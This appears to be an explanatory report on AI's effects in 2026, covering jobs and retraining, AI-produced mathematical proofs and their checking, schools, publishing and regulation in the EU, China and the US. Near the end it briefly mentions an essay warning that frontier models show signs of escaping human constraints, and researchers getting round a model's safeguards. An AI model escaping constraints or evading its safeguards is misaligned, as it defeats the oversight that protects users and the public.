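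Knowledge of a model's weaknesses also goes out of date. A programmer who learned in early 2025 not to give an agent a whole day's work was right at the time, but agents can now complete much longer tasks, and the same caution would have her doing a lot of work by hand needlessly. She could also trust a new model too much, because it can be better overall but worse at the particular task she used to delegate.

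Users also need longer to learn how reliable a better model is, because its mistakes are rarer. Suppose a user wants to be 95% sure that a model gets fewer than one in five tasks of a certain kind wrong. She needs to see it get 14 in a row right, since 0.8¹⁴ is just under 5%. To be equally sure that it fails less than once in 50 tasks, she needs 149 correct results in a row. If she checks five a day, this takes six working weeks, and she has to start again when the model changes. She can finish sooner by pooling results with colleagues, as long as they give the model similar work.

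Some habits remain useful with any model. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) reviews an experiment in which doctors interpreted chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another experiment, with 199 people, users accepted fewer bad recommendations when the software made them think harder, but they liked it less than simpler designs. Liu and colleagues suggest that people practise on exercises that include plausible errors, making their own judgement before they see the AI's. This trains them to notice mistakes in general, so it should stay useful for longer than a list of one model's faults.

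Users need to be most careful with work that is hard to check, such as strategic advice, because they get little feedback on it and models are weaker at some of it. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Who gains when tasks change

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker has to spend more time on the rest. A customer-support agent might stop searching manuals for answers and spend more time with angry customers.

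Inexperienced workers tend to gain most from AI help. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Those with two months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

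Fewer young people are getting the jobs in which AI could help them, even though they might seem to have the most to gain. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations rather than from jobs that disappeared.

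Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already had. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but is less able to replace knowledge gained through practice.

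They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at other firms. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes similar falls in hiring in the United Kingdom.

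The evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees initially had an employment rate five percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they count people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results can be right, because Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates as a whole, and their unemployment measure does not count a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop.

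### Whether people lose skills

A new support agent who uses an AI assistant and matches a more experienced colleague may have learned faster, or the assistant may be supplying knowledge she still lacks. We can't tell which by comparing their results while she uses the assistant. Liu and colleagues recommend occasionally giving less experienced workers a task to do without AI. If the agent still does well, she has learned the skill, but if she does no better than any other beginner, her earlier results depended on the assistant.

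Experienced workers could plausibly lose skills by relying on AI, but the experiments that Liu and colleagues review are poor evidence either way, because they mostly measure how people perform with AI. METR's second trial shows that people come to depend on AI. One programmer compared working without it to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. This is good evidence that people dislike working without AI, but it does not show that they have lost the skills to do so.

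Some lost skills don't matter. Few drivers, for example, need to know how to start a car with a crank. The skills most worth keeping are the ones people use to check AI's work, because without them a worker cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. Doing a task without AI every month or so would take a few hours and show whether those skills are fading.

Some people may never acquire these skills. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI can do the simple work, they will eventually have fewer experienced people to check the difficult work. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since a beginner it trains can leave for a competitor.

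### What helps people recover from losing a job

Losing a job is far more harmful than having to learn a new tool. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research showing that displaced workers can earn less for over a decade, and that some have unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and a higher risk of death. In one study, young men who lost a job initially earned 18.3% less, and still earned 9.1% less five years later.

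Savings give people time to look for a suitable job instead of taking the first offer. They have less effect on later pay. In one study, severance payments worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage.

Workers whose skills were ten percentage points more transferable lost 1% to 4% less in earnings. Whether the new job demanded more or less skill than the old one mattered even more. People who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. Part of this difference may be because more capable people find it easier to move up.

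Older workers find it harder to recover from losing a job. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lose their jobs are 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. Recovery is easier in towns with many employers because they offer more chances of a suitable job. In Sweden, displaced workers in thinly populated areas lost substantially more than those in densely populated ones.

Manning and Aguirre built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 US occupations by scoring each on these four factors, averaging the scores with equal weight and ranking the results from 0 to 100. They compared the index with AI exposure, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up greatly.

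| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

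Secretaries and marketing managers are about equally exposed to AI, but secretaries would usually find it much harder to recover from losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Most do clerical work, and their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many administrators.

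The index does not predict who will lose a job, and its occupational averages hide differences between workers, such as how much they have saved. It also treats older age, but not youth, as a disadvantage, although young people have borne most of the recent fall in hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job receives no severance pay and gains no work experience to help them find another. Manning and Aguirre warn that their evidence comes from ordinary job losses. If AI makes the same skill less valuable in many occupations at once, skills that look transferable today may not help.

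### Call centres

Call centres have given many people in poorer countries their first office job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such declines since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

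Revelio Labs also looked at where people in middle-income countries go when they leave their jobs. Half of those who move end up in other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. The number of these better jobs is still growing, so the problem is getting into them.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because the Philippine total covers more than call centres and ends earlier, and one country can gain work while the world total falls. AI may even help work move there. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries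 can trade labour more easily when AI lowers language barriers.

Punongbayan does not find the growth very reassuring. Firms might have hired more people without AI, and the industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. That cut may correct an overambitious forecast, and proposed US restrictions on foreign call centres could also reduce hiring. Based on the figures, he thinks the Philippines has time to prepare.

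### Retraining for a job that may also change

The usual advice to people who lose their jobs is to retrain. Studies of displaced workers partly support this, since those who move up to more demanding work eventually recover their earnings. But the workers who lose most are often the least likely to retrain. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that older displaced workers retrain, relocate and change occupation less often than younger ones.

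Workers near retirement may have good reasons not to retrain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year course costs a clerk £20,000 in fees and lost wages, and leads to a job that pays £5,000 a year more than she could otherwise earn. She needs four years in that job to recover the cost. If she retires three years after the course, she loses money even if the job never changes.

A younger clerk has longer to benefit, but AI may change the new job too. If there is a chance q each year that the extra pay disappears, she can expect £5,000/q in total over a long career. At 10% a year this is £50,000, and the course is a good investment. At 25% she breaks even, and at 40% she can expect to lose £7,500. A three-month course that costs £5,000 and adds £2,500 a year would break even at 50%. Short courses are therefore much safer when jobs are changing quickly, even if they raise pay less.

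The content of a course also matters. Manning and Aguirre describe a trade-off between training for one occupation, which pays better for people who stay in it, and general training, which makes it easier to change occupations. Faster change favours general training, but a course that is too general may not get anyone hired. Courses can also lose their effect. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of workplace training in coping with stress and change. The training had a small benefit that had mostly faded by the later follow-up. Occupational retraining has a different purpose, but this result is a reason to follow people for longer than a few weeks after a course.

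Punongbayan wants publicly funded courses to prepare people for jobs that employers are already trying to fill. He wants governments to judge those courses by how many trainees find work, stay in it and earn more. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships. Apprentices earn while they learn, so they risk much less than people who pay for a long course, and employers can change what they teach when the work changes.

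Retraining can still work even when the target job may change, as long as it is short or paid and leads to a current vacancy. It is much less promising for a whole occupation at once. If hundreds of thousands of clerks trained for the same new job, they would compete with one another and push down its pay. Many older clerks would also be too close to retirement to benefit, so direct financial help would be more useful to them than a course.

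## How mathematics, publishing and schools revise their rules

A retraining course helps a clerk find work partly because employers trust the certificate. They can't see what she has learned, so they rely on the certificate as a signal, meaning something easy to observe that usually goes with a quality hard to observe. Schools, universities and scientific journals produce such signals, and AI can imitate many of them.

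Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a class has understood a topic. Without AI, 80% of those students write a good essay at home, and so do 20% of the others. A student who writes a good essay then has an 80% chance of having understood the topic. If AI raises the two figures to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51%. The essays are better than before, but a teacher can learn almost nothing from a good one about whether the student understood the topic.

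An institution in this position needs a new signal or a better way to check the old one. Mathematicians already have a very good way to check proofs.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

For decades, mathematicians judged one another mainly by the theorems they proved, which were a good signal because proofs were hard to find. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how this should change, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives their conclusions. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the field as moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) notes that journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed under scarcity. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that a language model can now produce a decent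 result within an hour, with little or no human help. A new theorem is therefore a much weaker signal about the person who submits it.

Checking a proof has become much easier. Lean is a programming language for proofs in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*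 (2026).

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of that version. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

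An expert can spot the mistake in the statement of Fermat's theorem at a glance, but other statements are much longer. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff and dozens of AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom had managed to prove it. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

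OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts the same month, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so the presence of Lean code doesn't guarantee that the main result was checked. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

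### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

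OpenAI announced discoveries in three fields that day and arranged a group of outside experts for each. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the groups were to understand, verify and explain the proofs, check which earlier work they used, and decide how to release the material. The physicist David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee. The committee received a Lean proof and an informal version, which was 1,147 pages long according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

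The committee first checked whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones. OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas, Gross and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean could not have detected this, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

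Many mathematicians objected that the committee kept the proof secret during the review. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets experts publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But secrecy also keeps everyone else from looking for mistakes. OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts with about half unverified, and within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Public scrutiny can therefore find mistakes quickly too, although the first readers get no warning about which papers to distrust.

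The committee took less than a month to check the first proof. On 25 November it released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed. Physicists still have no agreed rule for handling the next proof. Douglas and colleagues want them to settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society, and will not delay further releases until then.

### Credit, understanding and training

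Mathematicians traditionally give most credit to whoever proves a result first. A dispute in September showed how badly this can work when AI produces results quickly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge for about a year on the equations of fluid motion. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports Buckmaster's account that they had a computer-checked proof by 22 August and then tried to turn difficult machine-written arguments into readable papers. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and had its own result in 88 hours.

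OpenAI's result concerned fluids pushed by an outside force, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that this was narrower than the original announcement. The two sides disagree about what they said to each other in private. But on Buckmaster's dates, a competitor caught up during the two weeks spent making a proof readable. That gives mathematicians a reason to publish first and explain later, or to keep their ideas secret. Shurui Liu describes colleagues who already keep ideas secret because other people or AI systems might use anything they disclose. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that competition among AI companies could damage their subject.

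Some authors now document their own contribution in detail. In its disclosure statement, *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) gives the dates of three talks at which its authors presented the main ideas, and names the seven lemmas and propositions that AI models helped to prove. Readers have to take the authors' word for how the rest was produced.

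The mathematicians at Harvard recommend giving less credit for the first proof of a result, especially if AI can find the argument with little effort, and more to people who turn a machine's proof into readable mathematics. Volunteers already do some of this work. In May, nine mathematicians checked and explained an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project to correct unclear proofs and missing citations in OpenAI's October manuscripts.

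The strongest objections came after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) argues that AI companies put technical validity above understanding and accountability, and that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The association also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean community's check largely resolves that doubt, but not the complaint about understanding. Mathematicians read proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and so far they have learned little from this one beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true.

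Students have the most to lose. Doctoral students traditionally learn research by solving modest open problems, and their solutions help them get jobs. If AI can solve such a problem in an hour, solving one is no longer good evidence of skill, though it may still be good practice. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports a survey by three graduate students at MIT, with 268 anonymous replies from doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Nearly 70% had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said that AI's rapid progress had reduced their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents to the same survey expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

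Worried people were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower. But the survey took place before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. More than half of those who used AI for research disliked it, yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind.

Etingof and Gerovitch propose judging young mathematicians more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and joint work. The Harvard report suggests that applicants could also submit explanatory videos, and that departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans, presumably because AI could solve the planned problems first. In September, *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) called for hiring committees to change their job advertisements in the current season. By mid-November,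 some committees had published advice and described changes to how they assess applications.

These new signals are harder to fake but take much longer to assess. If three professors together interviewed each of 300 applicants for half an hour, they would spend a total of 450 hours. A committee can look through 300 publication lists in a small fraction of that time.

### Scientific publishing

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A computer can't tell from a paper about a new drug whether the experiment took place as described. Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication, so publication is only as good a sign of quality as the review behind it. Careless papers used to be easier to spot because they were often badly written, but Shurui Liu warns that an AI system writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

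More papers also mean more reviewing. Suppose a field's 1,000 researchers submit 2,000 papers a year, and each paper needs three reviews. Each researcher then has to write six reviews a year, or twelve if AI doubles the number of papers. Even if AI also cuts the time for a review from six hours to four, each researcher's yearly reviewing time rises from 36 hours to 48. Journals could limit how many papers each author submits, but that would also delay good papers.

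AI reviewers could take over some of the work, though a favourable AI review is weak evidence that a paper is right. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading models found no error in twelve rounds of review. OSVerify, a specialised system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one. It also found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints in Liu's comparison. Liu helped develop OSVerify and selected the examples, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. An author can settle an alleged mistake in a proof by working through the step again, but in laboratory science that may require repeating the experiment.

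Software is more reliable for narrow checks that need no scientific judgement. Torres reports that an automated audit of half a million papers found more than 10,000 conflict-of-interest violations in peer review, or roughly one for every 50 papers. Such audits are useful to editors, but an impartial reviewer can still approve a false result.

Rules about authorship are less settled. In late October, Torres found no consensus among mathematicians on credit or disclosure, although individuals and small groups were publishing proposals faster than institutions could respond. The Harvard report suggests listing what each author did, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are unclear, it suggests that all authors should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, regardless of what a computer has checked. OpenAI's October manuscripts would not meet that standard because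 they list the company as the author and name no people.

Journals also can't control what appears elsewhere. The preprint site arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, holds submissions for a few days while moderators examine them. OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, so it needed no approval from arXiv or a journal. Stricter journal rules may therefore protect the value of a published paper without reducing the number of unchecked papers in circulation. Harlev urges journals and conferences, especially small ones, which can decide quickly, to change their criteria anyway.

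### Schools

Teachers need to know what a pupil has learned, and an essay may not show this if AI can write it. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

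A ban on AI can protect work that pupils do in front of a teacher, but it does much less for homework because a school can't supervise a pupil's phone at home. Teachers who want reliable evidence of learning still have to rely more on classroom writing, supervised tests or conversation. A district may also reasonably decide that young children should first learn to write without AI, even if nobody has yet measured its effect on their writing.

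There is little good evidence for either banning AI in schools or using it widely. Of 1,686 papers in a Stanford review, only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Without such a test, better marks among students who use AI could mean that AI helped them or that keener students are more likely to use it. In the 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

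Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026), in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, call AI an "arrival technology", a term they take from earlier researchers. Reforms in university science teaching usually began with researchers testing a method and then persuading teachers to adopt it, but AI reached classrooms before anyone had tested it. Calculators also came from outside education, but major new kinds appeared only about every ten years, which gave schools time to adapt. An AI tool may be obsolete within a semester, so even a good study of it may be out of date when it appears.

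If researchers begin a trial in September 2026, run it for one school year and need another year to analyse and publish the results, teachers will read them in autumn 2028, when pupils will be using models two years newer. A finding that one chatbot explains fractions badly may no longer be true by then, but evidence that pupils learn little when something else does their work should last longer, because it depends more on how people learn than on the model.

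Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein therefore suggest that universities organise reforms around ways of teaching instead of particular tools, and that teachers carry out small local inquiries with their students. Such inquiries are quick but can easily miss a real effect. With two classes of 30, teachers would more often than not fail to detect an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, and a gain of that size would be large for most teaching methods. To detect smaller effects reliably, many schools would have to ask the same question and pool their results.

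Los Angeles could get better evidence by ending its moratorium a term earlier in some schools, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare the two groups while the tools were still current. Otherwise teachers will have to set rules without that evidence. Balasubramanya (2026) argues in *Navigating the Risks of AI in Academia* that universities cannot wait for the technology to stop changing, and that their principles can stay fixed while the tools change.

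### A hobby community that closed

Some communities don't find a new signal. The website decomp.dev served hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. A program turns a game's readable source code into instructions for the machine, and the hobbyists work backwards from those instructions. This used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because software can automatically compare the result with the original game.

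By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do much of this work. On 15 October the site announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby, as 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). People who only wanted the source code benefit because they can get it sooner. But many volunteers presumably also enjoyed solving hard puzzles together and earning one another's respect, which faster output does not replace.

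Jazzband, a group of open-source programmers, decided to close in March. It let every member change its shared code directly, which required trusting strangers. Its founder, quoted in Willison (2026), said that only one in ten AI-generated contributions met project standards, so open membership was no longer safe. Jazzband lacked the capacity to check contributions, whereas decomp.dev lost its community even though its members could check theirs automatically.

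### What makes quick adjustment possible

Institutions can accept new results quickly when the results are easy to verify, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But easy verification does not give them a new way to choose professors or train students. It can even remove the need for an institution, because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check.

Central authority makes it easier to change a rule. Each of the two school districts could change its rules with one decision, while the Harvard recommendations bind no mathematics department. But a central decision can spread a mistake to every school, and the districts had little evidence when they decided. Mathematics departments that try different hiring rules will take longer to agree, but they can learn from one another's results.

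Spare staff are probably the most important of the three for institutions that certify people. Talks, oral examinations and supervised work all take an expert's time for every candidate, and the Harvard report says its changes may temporarily add to professors' work. Money can help, and the Simons Foundation, a research funder, has started a $15 million programme for mathematicians, partly to support workshops on standards for AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for some of it, so mathematicians will be setting rules for AI tools with money from the companies that make them. Even with enough money, a university that switches to oral examinations next year will need to find enough qualified examiners.

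## How governments respond

A school district can ban AI with one decision, but a national government that wants to control AI companies usually needs a new law, which can take years to pass, or emergency powers that legislators created for another purpose. In 2026, governments used both new laws and emergency powers. Australia's government also had to deal with an incident that it learned about three months after it happened.

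### Legislation in Europe and China

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts it |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI start to apply |
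| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the rules for high-risk systems |
| 27 July 2026 | The delay takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for most of the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products |

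The Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The law had already passed, but policymakers needed more time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses would have to follow, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The delay took effect six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A company that sorts job applications with AI therefore had to prepare for August while lawmakers were still negotiating the postponement.

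At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about 22-fold during the extra 16 months. This matters less than it might seem for a rule about loans, because a weak model can treat an applicant as unfairly as a strong one. Delaying the rules for general-purpose models would do more damage, but the EU did not postpone those. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office, which enforces them, kept August 2026 as the date for its full enforcement role. The same amendment also banned some further uses of AI and widened the office's powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators can correct an existing law much faster than they could write it. This amendment took eight months from proposal to taking effect, compared with more than three years for the original law.

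Chinese regulators can move faster because they can issue binding measures without a legislative vote. They proposed rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought them into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. But the rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and people who object have few ways to challenge the rules.

China plans broader legislation. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up work on AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according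 to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). These are statements of intent and do not show how strict the eventual rules will be.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits and incident reports from large AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that, like the draft, the bill was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones.

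Over the summer, incidents involving AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers alarmed members of both parties. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes senators pressing their leaders for a vote in mid-September. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven AI bills had passed committee by then but none had reached the House floor.

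By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
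| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the June draft's central idea had been dropped within six months. That change may have lost the FRONTIER Act some support, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

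The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay has a practical reason, since a government can order a halt on the first day but needs time to recruit people who can test models. Until those people are hired, the Secretary would have to rely on evidence from others to decide which models to halt.

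### Emergency action after Claude Mythos Preview

The US government first responded to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it was announced, when the Treasury and Federal Reserve met the heads of five large banks. Officials could arrange the meeting quickly partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, according to Bloomberg Government. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks three days later, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

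Officials needed no new law to warn the banks, but the Washington meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, as Ovais Rehman Shah points out in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. If criminals later broke into one of the banks through the kind of flaw that officials described, shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring the warning. A court would then have to work out what officials had said from the memories of people with a stake in the answer. Shah wants regulators to define in advance when they will call such meetings, and to give each bank a confidential summary that its risk committee must consider. Officials may prefer to leave no record because one could limit their later choices, but Shah replies that each bank's lawyers will then decide for themselves what the warning required. Writing a summary would have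 taken officials a day or two, so they could have avoided this confusion with little delay.

The next step, an executive order, took eight weeks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed it on 2 June, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The signed order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days should be enough to run tests that evaluators have already prepared, but it may be too short for unfamiliar questions, since METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying only whether AI was speeding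 up research.

The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. As Just Security explains, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new law.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. A company that does not know its users' nationalities has few other ways to comply with such an order. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

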